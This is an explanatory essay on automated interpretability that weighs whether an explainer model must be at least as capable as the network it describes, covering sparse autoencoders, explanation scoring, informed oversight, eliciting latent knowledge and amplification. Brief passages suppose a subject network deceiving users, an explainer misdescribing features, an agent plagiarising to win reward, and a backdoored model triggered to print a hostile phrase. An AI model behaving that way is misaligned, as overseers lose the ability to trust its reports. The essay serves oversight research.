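# Whether explaining a neural network requires an explainer at least as capable as the network

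## How one model explains another, and what "as capable" could mean

Automated interpretability is the use of one machine-learning model to describe, in plain language, what the parts of another model do. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues) brought the approach to language models in May 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The model or person that writes the descriptions is called the explainer, and the network being described is the subject network, though some papers call it the target or the donor. GPT-4 was far stronger than GPT-2, but researchers disagree about whether an explainer must be that much stronger than its subject, or even as strong. The answer matters most for the strongest networks, since nothing stronger exists to explain them.

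### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these numbers. The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a lot of text through the network, find the places in the text where the neuron's activation is highest, and look for what they have in common.

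Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they become active in several unrelated contexts, so no short description fits them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) start from the hypothesis that superposition causes this. Under superposition, a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. The directions overlap, but each is used so rarely that they seldom interfere. A direction that tends to stand for one recognisable thing is called a feature.

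A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list c of feature activations, with any negative value set to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by the matching entry in c and adds up the results, which gives x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

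‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The squared difference grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The sum of the feature activations, ‖c‖₁, grows when many features are active at once, so training pushes most activations to zero on each token. The constant α sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer features.

Cunningham and colleagues used this method to find features for simple things, including one that is active on apostrophes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at the AI company Anthropic. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One feature is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and is also active on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Roughly 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of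 ten million tokens. Researchers turned to models for labelling because that still leaves some 12 million features to label.

### The explain-and-score procedure

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons one at a time. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the researchers ran GPT-2 over 50,000 text samples, recorded the neuron's activation at every token, and kept the twenty samples with the highest activations. Random samples had proved less useful to the explainer. They then gave GPT-4 tokens from these samples, each with its activation, and asked for a short statement of what the neuron is active on. Cunningham and colleagues repeated the procedure on SAE features. They cut the text into fragments of 64 tokens, rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and showed GPT-4 five of the top twenty fragments.

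A description can sound right and still be wrong, so the procedure tests it. A scorer, which Bills and colleagues call the simulator, receives the description and some text without the true activations, and predicts the activation at each token. The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true values. It is 1 when the two rise and fall together in exact proportion, near 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when the scorer tends to predict activity in the wrong places.

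Suppose the description is "bodies of water" and the test text is "the river and lake shore". The true activations on the five tokens are 0, 8, 0, 6 and 1, and the scorer predicts 0, 10, 0, 5 and 0. Both lists average 3. Subtracting 3 from each entry gives −3, 5, −3, 3, −2 for the true values and −3, 7, −3, 2, −3 for the predictions. Multiplying these pairwise and adding the products gives 65. The squares of the true differences add up to 56 and those of the predicted differences to 80, so the correlation is 65 / √(56 × 80), or about 0.97. If the description had been "conjunctions", the scorer might have predicted 10 on "and" and 0 elsewhere, for a correlation of about −0.45. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so doubling them all would not change it.

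Real scores are rarely so high. Among descriptions of the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. In its summary of the 2023 work, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

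These scores depend a good deal on the test text. Most components are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. Researchers therefore tend to mix strongly activating passages with random ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores fell significantly when they used random passages alone.

A low score also has several possible causes. The explainer may have missed the pattern, the scorer may have misapplied a good description, or there may be no short description to find. OpenAI concedes that a neuron may stand for many things at once, or for a single concept that people have no word for. This matters for any experiment that varies the explainer, because scores change with the explainer's size, but we can't tell from the score alone whether the explainer failed or nobody could have described the component briefly.

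### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token is expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue that the exact number also matters less for SAE features, which are active in so few contexts that the main thing to predict is whether they are active at all. They treat a description as a classifier that sorts text into activating and non-activating, and use two yes-or-no scores that cost at most a fifth as much as the token-by-token predictions.

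In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and uses the description to pick out those that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the description fits the marked tokens. A description that names the right word but misses the context the feature requires can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. When they had people rate how well descriptions fitted the text, fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

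EleutherAI, the research group where much of this work took place, uses a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate the two ways a description can fail. The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers every case where the feature is active but also many where it is not. "'Stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses every case with "won't", though it produces no false alarms. The broad description may still get a good correlation score, especially if the test text contains few other uses of "stop". Detection can reveal the error if the non-activating passages include such uses, but passages drawn at random seldom do.

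The usual summary of these yes-or-no answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on activating and non-activating items. EleutherAI's detection test used fifty activating passages and twenty non-activating ones for each feature. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 71% of the items, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, which is chance.

The procedure is now cheap enough for routine use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 described 540 features of a small Llama model, using 40 examples per feature, for about $50, including $45 for scoring.

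However, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that high fuzzing scores are possible without using the description. Chen examined fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public library of features, where most activating passages had been cropped so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and found no sign that the models relied on this cue, though only a few items could have revealed it. Even so, a fuzzing score of 0.84 alone is weak evidence that a description is good. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can achieve without the description.

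### What counts as explaining

All of these scores grade a label for one component, nearly always an input-side label, which describes what makes the component active. What makes such a label good is still open to dispute. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other landmarks. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the feature's activity has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming features after their top examples gives a false sense of security.

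Predicting the effect of an intervention is a different task. In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes an activation and observes what the network does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might help capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the input-side label would be the same in both cases. EleutherAI describes a feature that made "she" and "her" more likely as the next word, but was active on a mix of function words and punctuation in which the explainer could find no pattern. Its output-side description, "promotes feminine pronouns", is short and clear. Paulo and colleagues use a separate score for descriptions of this kind. Bills and colleagues also tried a causal test, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's output changed, but they mostly relied on correlation because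 the test took a lot of compute.

The most ambitious sense of "explain" is to account for the behaviour of the whole network. One version, which Cunningham and colleagues call an "ambitious dream", is a complete list of a model's features that people can understand and use to guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone. That would require more than good labels. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of a small model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40, so the features had left out something the model was using. A list of features also doesn't show how one gives rise to another. OpenAI similarly notes that its neuron descriptions record a correlation without the mechanism behind it, so they could fail badly on text unlike the test text.

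Papers differ in which of these tasks they set. For instance, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train models to describe what features encode and the causal structure of activations. They also add another task, identifying which words of an input influenced the output. A finding about one task may not carry over to another.

### What counts as capable

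"Capable" can mean several things. The easiest to measure is size, which usually means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but can also mean the amount of computation used in training. Atkinson and Feucht put the largest GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and mention an estimate of about 1.75 trillion for GPT-4, so the explainer in the 2023 work was perhaps a thousand times larger than the model it explained. Size is a rough guide at best, since two models of equal size can differ greatly in what they can do.

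General ability is closer to what most people mean by "capable". It is how well a model reasons, follows instructions and copes with unfamiliar problems across many fields. A model can have general ability without being good at the subject network's own task, or be good at the task without having general ability. For example, a language model that can write a good essay about Go may play it badly, while a Go program that beats every human player cannot write a sentence. If the language model has to explain the Go program, it is not obvious which of the two counts as more capable.

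"Capable" could also mean knowing the domain. Even a large explainer will struggle to say what distinguishes two features that are active only on Thai text if it cannot read Thai, while a smaller model that knows the language may find it easy. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research agenda for a system in which experts in a field question a model, receive explanations grounded in their own expertise, and order corrections without knowing how AI systems work inside. Such experts might have less general ability than the model and still be the right people to judge an explanation.

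### The parity claim

Given the meanings above, the parity claim that an explainer must be at least as capable as the subject network is several claims. One can hold that a small model will never account for all of a large model's behaviour, but that it can label most of the large model's features well. Paulo and colleagues suggest one reason to take the claim seriously even for labels. They argue that to say which inputs activate a feature, an explainer has to approximate the computation that leads up to it, which may be hard when the subject network is highly capable and its task is difficult.

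The question matters in practice because OpenAI's 2023 plan was to eventually interpret its largest models and so detect safety problems before and after release. OpenAI saw it as a strength of the method that explanations would improve as models did. But that improvement comes from using newer models as explainers, and people may have no more reason to trust a new explainer than the network it describes. If the network might deceive its users, an equally capable related model might misdescribe the network's features.

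Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, and Anthropic illustrates it with models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Jan Leike, who also worked on the 2023 neuron study, as conceding that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman. If an explainer must be at least as capable as the network it explains, automated interpretability will become harder to rely on just as models become superhuman, because any explainer strong enough for the job will itself need inspecting. If a weaker explainer is enough, even if only for labelling features, then an older model that people have had time to test could go on labelling the features of newer ones.

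## The case that the explainer must match the network

The case for the parity claim is easiest to judge when it concerns a single feature, since labelling features one at a time is most of what automated interpretability does. It has three premises:

1. To describe what activates a feature, an explainer has to recognise the pattern that the activating inputs share.
2. To recognise the pattern, the explainer has to approximate the computation that produces the feature.
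3. A network that is much more capable than the explainer has some features whose computation is beyond the explainer.

A weaker explainer will therefore fail to describe some of the stronger network's features. This conclusion is weaker than the parity claim might suggest, because most features of a very capable network could still represent apostrophes, place names and other things that a modest explainer recognises easily. But the features that a weaker explainer gets wrong may matter most, because if the network has an ability that no person or older model has, that ability probably depends on some of them.

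### Does recognising a pattern mean computing it?

Most people would accept that an explainer must recognise a pattern to describe it. Whether recognising it takes a computation like the network's is more contentious. Paulo and colleagues argue that it does, writing that explaining a feature through its inputs "requires approximating the computation of the subject model leading up to that feature". Their example is a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes words about reputation more likely. The feature is active where such a word is likely to come next, so an explainer has to predict the next word to pick out those passages, and this is the task Google trained Gemma to do. The feature scored only 0.6 on detection. They use such cases to recommend describing features by their effect on the output, because those descriptions can stay simple when the pattern of inputs is complicated.

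How demanding the premise is depends on what counts as approximating. A description only has to sort inputs the same way the feature does, so the explainer doesn't have to retrace the network's steps. Sometimes the explainer doesn't even need to be able to sort every input itself. Someone who sees 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 can write "prime numbers" without being able to tell whether 113,327 is prime, because they only have to work out the easy cases to find a description that also covers the hard ones.

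The explainer also has some advantages over the network. Paulo and colleagues gave theirs forty activating passages to compare, whereas the network processes each passage separately. An explainer can also reason at length, while the network must compute the feature in the layers below it. So a model that couldn't compute the feature in so few steps might still work out what it represents. The evidence that these advantages help is weak, though. In the same experiments, more examples raised scores only slightly, and asking the explainer to reason step by step made no significant difference.

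The remaining premise is that the explainer must already have the concept or be able to build it from examples. An explainer could meet this requirement for most features without matching the network's general ability. If it lacks the concept, it will usually still write an explanation, which may score well.

### A wrong description with a good score

Suppose a feature is active only on the prime numbers up to 100. An explainer without the concept of a prime looks at activating examples such as 7, 13, 31, 59 and 83, and writes "odd numbers not ending in 5". There are 40 such numbers up to 100. They include 23 of the 25 primes (all except 2 and 5) and 17 numbers that are not prime, such as 9, 21 and 91. The description is correct for 23 of the 25 activating numbers (92%) and for 58 of the 75 others (77%), which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.85.

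In practice that would pass for a good description. It is slightly better than the 0.838 that language models achieved in the fuzzing runs that Chen examined. Yet the description has missed what the activating numbers have in common, which is that nothing divides them except 1 and themselves. Other rules that never mention primes do about as well or better:

| Description | Primes accepted (of 25) | Other numbers accepted (of 75) | Balanced accuracy |
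|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 24 | 26 | 0.81 |
| Odd numbers not ending in 5 | 23 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Odd numbers not ending in 5, except multiples of 3 | 22 | 4 | 0.91 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 and every number above 1 that none of them divides | 25 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last rule first fails at 121, which is 11 × 11, so a test that stopped at 100 could not distinguish it from the correct description.

A larger test doesn't necessarily help. Among the numbers up to 1,000, "odd numbers not ending in 5" accepts 166 of the 168 primes and 234 of the 832 other numbers. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.85, although most of the numbers it accepts are now not prime. Testing the description only on numbers that fit it helps more. It accepts every number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so its balanced accuracy on those numbers falls to 0.5. The explainer doesn't need the concept of a prime to run this test, because the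 feature's activations show that 9 and 21 are exceptions. It can then exclude multiples of 3, and later multiples of 7, without ever arriving at the concept of a prime.

Real cases could be worse. In this example, people know what a prime is, so they can see what the explainer missed. If a feature stood for a concept nobody had, there would be no better description to compare with, and 0.85 might look like the best anyone could do.

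### Informed oversight and latent knowledge

The worry is older than automated interpretability. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a version he calls informed oversight. An overseer, either a person or a model, trains an agent by rewarding its actions. Suppose the agent is asked to write an original story and copies passages from an obscure book. Even a very clever overseer will reward the plagiarism if it doesn't know the book. Christiano concludes that the overseer has to know everything the agent knows, which is a stronger requirement than being more capable overall.

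The requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because the overseer doesn't have to understand everything about how the agent works. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data. Running a regression is much easier than choosing the coefficients by hand, but the fitted model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

The wiki page *informed oversight* points out that an obvious remedy, letting the overseer inspect the agent's internal workings, works only if the overseer already understands something about the agent's "mental architecture". Automated interpretability is meant to provide that understanding, but it relies on an explainer to make sense of the activations, so the explainer faces the same difficulty the overseer had.

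Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned the problem into a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will record. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera, the forecast video may still show a diamond, even though the predictor's activations contain the information that the diamond is gone. They consider training a second model, the reporter, to read those activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can grade the answers only in cases they understand. A reporter that translated the information in the activations would get good grades, but so would one that answered with whatever a person watching the video would believe, because the two would give different answers only when the person was mistaken.

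As in the prime example, the wrong answer here fits every case the weaker party can check. But this does not directly support the parity claim. The reporter has full access to the activations and can be arbitrarily capable, and the question is about a diamond, which people understand. Training can still produce the wrong reporter because people can't grade the hard cases. An explainer that matched the network would have the same problem if people less capable than the network had trained it by grading its descriptions.

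### Olah's curve

Neither problem depends on networks having concepts that people lack. The premise that some features are beyond a weaker explainer does seem to depend on such concepts. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected them to appear eventually. Evan Hubinger described Olah's view that year in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, including a curve showing how easy networks are to interpret as they become stronger.

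The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression, for instance, is just a list of coefficients. The curve then falls because, according to Olah, somewhat larger models can't fully represent the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

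If the curve is right, the parity claim is false as a general rule. As networks improve from muddled concepts to human level, they become easier for the same explainer to explain. Explaining them gets harder only when they start using concepts the explainer doesn't share.

Even there, Olah expected less difficulty than the premise requires. In the comments on Hubinger's post, he called its account of his views "pretty accurate". When a reader asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate wildly. He thought the program must have abstractions that human players don't have, but hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected the abstractions beyond the peak to be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them, and to take more and more effort to understand. Explanation would then take more effort as networks improved, but there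 would be no point at which a weaker explainer had to fail.

Hubinger suggested that the final fall in interpretability is an artifact of assuming a human overseer. He thought that interpretability might keep rising or level off with an "amplified" overseer, a person helped by AI systems. Someone who holds the parity claim could accept this, because the overseer becomes more capable along with the network.

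The evidence for the curve was slight. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan objected that image classifiers only appear to use human-like concepts. He said that nobody had worked out in enough detail how the networks construct these concepts, and that a wide enough search for images that strongly activate a neuron turns up bizarre pictures that don't look like anything. He also argued that, on both sides of the peak, a concept can be easy to understand and still be hard to find. People understand each other's concepts well, but neuroscientists can't recover all of those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry. If the same is true of networks, an explainer that shares all of a network's concepts may still fail to match them to the right features.

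Whether strong networks use concepts that weaker explainers can't grasp is an empirical question. Some people think no experiment is needed to answer it, because they believe nothing can understand a system more complex than itself.

### Can a system model something more complex than itself?

The simplest version of this argument is about storage. An explainer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible memory states. If there are more than 2ⁿ possible networks of a certain size, the explainer must represent some different networks in the same way, so it can't hold a complete and exact model of every network of that size.

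This is correct, but it proves too much to help defenders of the parity claim. An explainer needs some of its memory for its own working, so an explainer the same size as the network would also fail. The explainer would have to be larger, and nobody could ever explain the largest network. Yet a system can sometimes contain a description of itself. Short programs known as quines, for example, print their own complete source code. They do this by using the same piece of text twice, once as instructions and once as the text to be printed.

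More importantly, the argument is about holding a complete model of the network all at once, which automated interpretability doesn't require. GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons one at a time, and the descriptions went into a file. With outside storage, the size of the whole network no longer limits what an explainer can do. Christiano draws a comparison with a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any other Turing machine's program, given enough tape to write on. It doesn't have to be more complicated than the machine it imitates, and only takes somewhat longer to run the program.

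Descriptions also leave things out. "Active on the names of bridges" may be a good label for a feature even though it omits the thousands of weights that produce the feature. Only the most ambitious kind of explanation comes close to a complete model. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, described that ambition in the same comments as an interpretable network that could replace the original without affecting accuracy. Olah thought even this was possible without anyone holding the entire network in mind. He imagined converting a network into readable code, which *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* compares in size to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People maintain the kernel by understanding it in parts.

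However, outside storage doesn't give an explainer concepts it lacks. A clerk with enough paper could work through a network's arithmetic by hand and get the right output without learning why it was right. An explainer could keep a perfect record of which numbers activate the prime feature and still describe it as "odd numbers not ending in 5". So the storage argument doesn't weaken the case for parity, which depends on whether the explainer can understand each component on its own.

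### Dividing the work among weak explainers

An explainer less capable than the network may still be able to describe each component, because networks build complicated features out of simpler ones. Suppose every neuron in a network performs one elementary operation on two neurons in the layer below. More than four billion paths then connect a neuron in layer 32 to the input, so describing that neuron directly in terms of the input could be hopeless. But if the explainer already has descriptions of the neurons in layer 31, it only has to describe one elementary operation. A larger network would then need more descriptions but not harder ones, and the ability required of the explainer would stay the same.

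The work of predicting the prime feature can also be divided. To sort the numbers up to 100, one worker could check for multiples of 2, others could check for multiples of 3, 5 and 7, and a last worker could combine their answers. None of them would need to know what a prime is, and nobody would have written "prime numbers" as the explanation. The team could predict the feature perfectly but could report only its own procedure.

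Christiano has worked on this idea for years under the name "amplification". A person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to assistants, who can pass smaller parts to assistants of their own. Christiano calls the idealised form HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In practice, models would learn to play the assistants. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he asks whether a large enough team of this kind could carry out every kind of effective reasoning, or whether some kinds are "fundamentally" beyond people.

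To make the question precise, Christiano has to say what a computation believes. He is deliberately generous about this. If a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, he is willing to say that the program "knows" that 113,327 is prime. He then defines what it means for one set of beliefs to dominate another. Write E for an observer's expectations, E₁ for the team's and E₂ for those ascribed to the computation. The team dominates the computation, in the observer's eyes, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs:

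E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

After the observer learns Φ, its best guess about X is whatever it expects the team to say. Suppose X is the chance that a plan will work. If the observer learns that the team's estimate is 70% and the computation's estimate is 20%, the observer settles on 70%, because the team has already taken into account everything the computation could add. A team is universal if it dominates every computation in this way.

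No fixed team can manage that, since there are always computations with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the team grow with the computation it has to understand, and hopes the team need only be slightly more powerful than that computation. This concedes much of the parity claim, because the team as a whole must be slightly more capable than its subject, although its members can be much weaker. Whether a weaker explainer suffices then depends on whether "the explainer" means one member or the whole team, and a large team of weak members may need a lot of resources.

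Christiano also considers what might defeat such a team. When a computation deduces its conclusions from a few assumptions, the members can follow each step, check that the assumptions predict past data well, and so come to trust the same conclusions. A harder case is a program that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it. If people are in the room, the simulation may contain a lot of information about them, but the team can check the movement of each atom and still not know that the simulation contains people. Christiano suggests searching for hypotheses that connect the atoms to facts about people, and keeping the ones that explain what the team can observe.

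The simulated room poses the same problem as the prime feature, on a larger scale. In both, the members can follow every small step, but somebody still has to think of the concept that makes sense of the steps together. A search may find that concept, but a search limited to hypotheses the team can state won't find one the team can't express. Christiano himself thinks none of the practical schemes he lists, some of which would use interpretability tools, is plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

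### When features interact

Decomposition also assumes that descriptions of the parts add up to a description of the whole. Neurons make this doubtful. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 3, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. Two features each contribute 2 when active. The neuron outputs 0 if only one is active and 1 if both are. Someone who studied each feature separately would conclude that neither affects the neuron's output.

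The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of active features. Twenty active features form 190 pairs and over a million possible groups. An average token in Claude 3 Sonnet activates at most 300 features, which form up to 44,850 pairs. If many of these combinations matter, most of the explaining would remain to be done even after every feature was labelled correctly.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much these interactions matter in small language models. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from a shared set of features. The paper tests understanding with proofs. Anyone can prove how well a network performs on a dataset by running it on every example, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't require understanding the network. Someone who understands the network should be able to give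 a shorter proof that its error is below some limit.

A proof based on a crosscoder replaces each layer's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and keeps track of how wrong the result could be. If ε is the largest possible error at a layer, then:

ε(this layer) ≤ K × ε(previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. When K is greater than 1, the limit on the error grows from layer to layer even if no new error is added. Errors can also compound in the imaginary network, because each description relies on descriptions of the layer below. If each layer's descriptions kept 90% of what mattered and the losses multiplied, only about 3% would be left after 32 layers.

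The paper measures interaction as the part of the new error that comes from treating features one at a time. For each neuron and token, the contributions of every feature except the largest contributor count as interaction. In standard crosscoders trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest contributor supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Keeping only the largest contributor at each neuron in one layer preserved just 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered.

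GPT-4o's labels for the same kind of crosscoder matched 90% of strongly activating examples and excluded 91% of non-activating ones. So a network can depend heavily on how its features combine even when the labels for individual features are accurate.

However, interactions depend partly on the method. When the researchers penalised interaction during training, keeping only the largest feature preserved 63% of the recovered performance instead of 10%. A stronger penalty left the label scores almost unchanged, at 88% and 92%, but halved the performance that the full reconstruction could recover. Choosing features differently can therefore make a network easier to explain piece by piece, within limits. The interactions that remain have some structure. The researchers grouped features by how strongly they interacted and asked GPT-4o to pick which of five descriptions belonged to a group. It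 was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Other results are less encouraging for decomposition. The limits the paper proves for a whole model are too loose to be informative, and the measure covers only one type of layer. It leaves out attention, which a model uses to combine information from different tokens. The researchers also examined a model with a planted flaw that made it print a hostile phrase whenever a trigger word appeared. The trigger and some of the hostile output involved much more interaction than ordinary text. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that labels for single features may poorly describe the behaviour people most want to detect.

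GPT-4o is far more capable than a model that can only write simple stories, but its labels left out the interactions because the procedure had it label one feature at a time. A more capable explainer given the same task would have left them out too, so none of this shows that the explainer was too weak.

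## The view that more capability helps only up to a point

According to the threshold view, an explainer needs enough ability to see the pattern in what activates a component. To label a feature that is active on court documents, for example, it has to read the passages, notice where they come from and write a clear sentence. Being able to prove new theorems as well gives it no obvious advantage at this task. Past the threshold, other factors limit how good the description can be, such as which examples the explainer sees and whether the component has a short description at all.

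The view also holds that explaining a more capable network takes about as much ability as explaining a less capable one. This would be true if an explainer could always build on descriptions of simpler components. Sceptics doubt it because a more capable network's methods could take more ability to follow, even one step at a time.

Someone who accepts the parity claim can agree that scores level off as explainers improve. They would expect this to happen once the explainer matches the subject network, and so to take a better explainer when the network is stronger. The table shows the scores each view predicts:

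| Explainer | Threshold view, any subject | Parity claim, weak subject | Parity claim, medium subject | Parity claim, strong subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | low | high | low | low |
| Medium | high | high | high | low |
| Strong | high | high | high | high |

The two views lead to the same predictions for a medium subject network. An experiment that tries several explainers on one network can therefore find that scores level off without favouring either view. To tell the views apart, researchers also have to vary the subject network.

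### The 2023 neuron experiments

Bills and colleagues varied the size of the explainer, the scorer and the subject network one at a time. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores rose slowly as the explainer grew. OpenAI reports that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. So in 2023 the best explainer had apparently not reached the point where more ability stops helping.

The size of the subject network mattered more. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as it grows, and OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. The drop seems to count against the threshold view, since the same method did worse on larger networks. But the parity claim doesn't account for the drop either, because GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model at the time and so was presumably at least as capable as any network it described.

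A better explanation may be that many of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each has more than one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that insisting on a single description produces vague generalisations, and instead sorts a neuron's activity into separate meanings before describing each one. If neurons in larger networks have more meanings, scores would fall even with a perfect explainer.

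Another experiment by Bills and colleagues supports this. They looked for directions in the activations that GPT-4 could explain, starting from random ones. GPT-4 described a direction, the scorer predicted its activations from the description, and the researchers adjusted the direction to match the predictions better, then repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The comparison is biased toward the directions because the researchers had adjusted them to raise this score. The network also may not use these directions for anything. Even so, GPT-4 could write high-scoring descriptions when it was given something describable.

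Later work also casts doubt on the idea that depth is the problem. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Their labels' average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored lowest in the earliest layers and about the same in all the others.

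Llama 3.1 8B is also more than five times the size of the largest GPT-2, yet the descriptions of its neurons scored much higher. The most common scores in each layer were close to 0.5 or above, while those in the 2023 work were mostly close to 0. The two projects used different texts, scorers and prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. But a larger subject network evidently doesn't necessarily lead to worse descriptions.

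### Several explainers on one network

The clearest evidence that scores level off comes from Paulo and colleagues, who gave features of Gemma 2 9B to three models and a person. They tested each description on 100 activating passages, chosen to include weak activations as well as strong ones, and 100 non-activating passages. Besides fuzzing, detection and simulation, they used an embedding score. For this, a small model converts the description and the passages into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how similar they are to the description. The score is the chance that an activating passage ranks above a non-activating one. These are the median scores:

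| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Descriptions by Claude, the larger Llama and the person scored within 0.01 of each other on fuzzing and detection. The smaller Llama, with roughly a ninth of the larger one's parameters, did worse, but on fuzzing its lead over random descriptions was still about three quarters of the larger one's. Paulo and colleagues conclude that larger explainers write better descriptions but that the benefit tends to level off.

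Both views predict this pattern for a medium-sized subject network. The explainer that fell behind was slightly smaller than Gemma 2 9B, and the two that levelled off were probably much larger. A defender of the parity claim could say that the curve flattened where that claim predicts, while a defender of the threshold view could say that an 8B model falls just short of the ability that labelling requires, whatever the subject network.

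It is also unclear how much worse the smaller model was. Its fuzzing and detection results as an explainer match those that Paulo and colleagues report for the same model as a scorer, down to the quartiles. That would be a surprising coincidence, so one set may be a copying error. The embedding score, which doesn't use a Llama model as scorer, also fell, from 0.67 to 0.64. So the smaller model was probably worse, but perhaps not by as much as 0.06.

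The person scored highest on simulation, 0.36 to Claude's 0.30, and may have noticed something about the strength of the activations that the yes-or-no tests didn't measure. But this is weak evidence that people still had an advantage, because the person described only 100 features and the simulation scores also come from only 100.

Scores depended more on what was being explained than on which model explained it. With Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, SAE features of Gemma 2 9B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, while its neurons scored 0.62 even after Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 most active neurons on each token. The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, where features scored 0.81 and neurons 0.55. Replacing the 8B explainer with the 70B one raised scores by at most 0.06. This fits the threshold view well, since a stronger explainer could do little to improve explanations of components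 that had no short description.

### A small explainer trained for the job

Labelling neurons is an unusual task, and a small model might do it badly for lack of practice, so the difference between the two Llama explainers may not reflect general ability. Choi and colleagues at the interpretability lab Transluce tried training explainers for the task.

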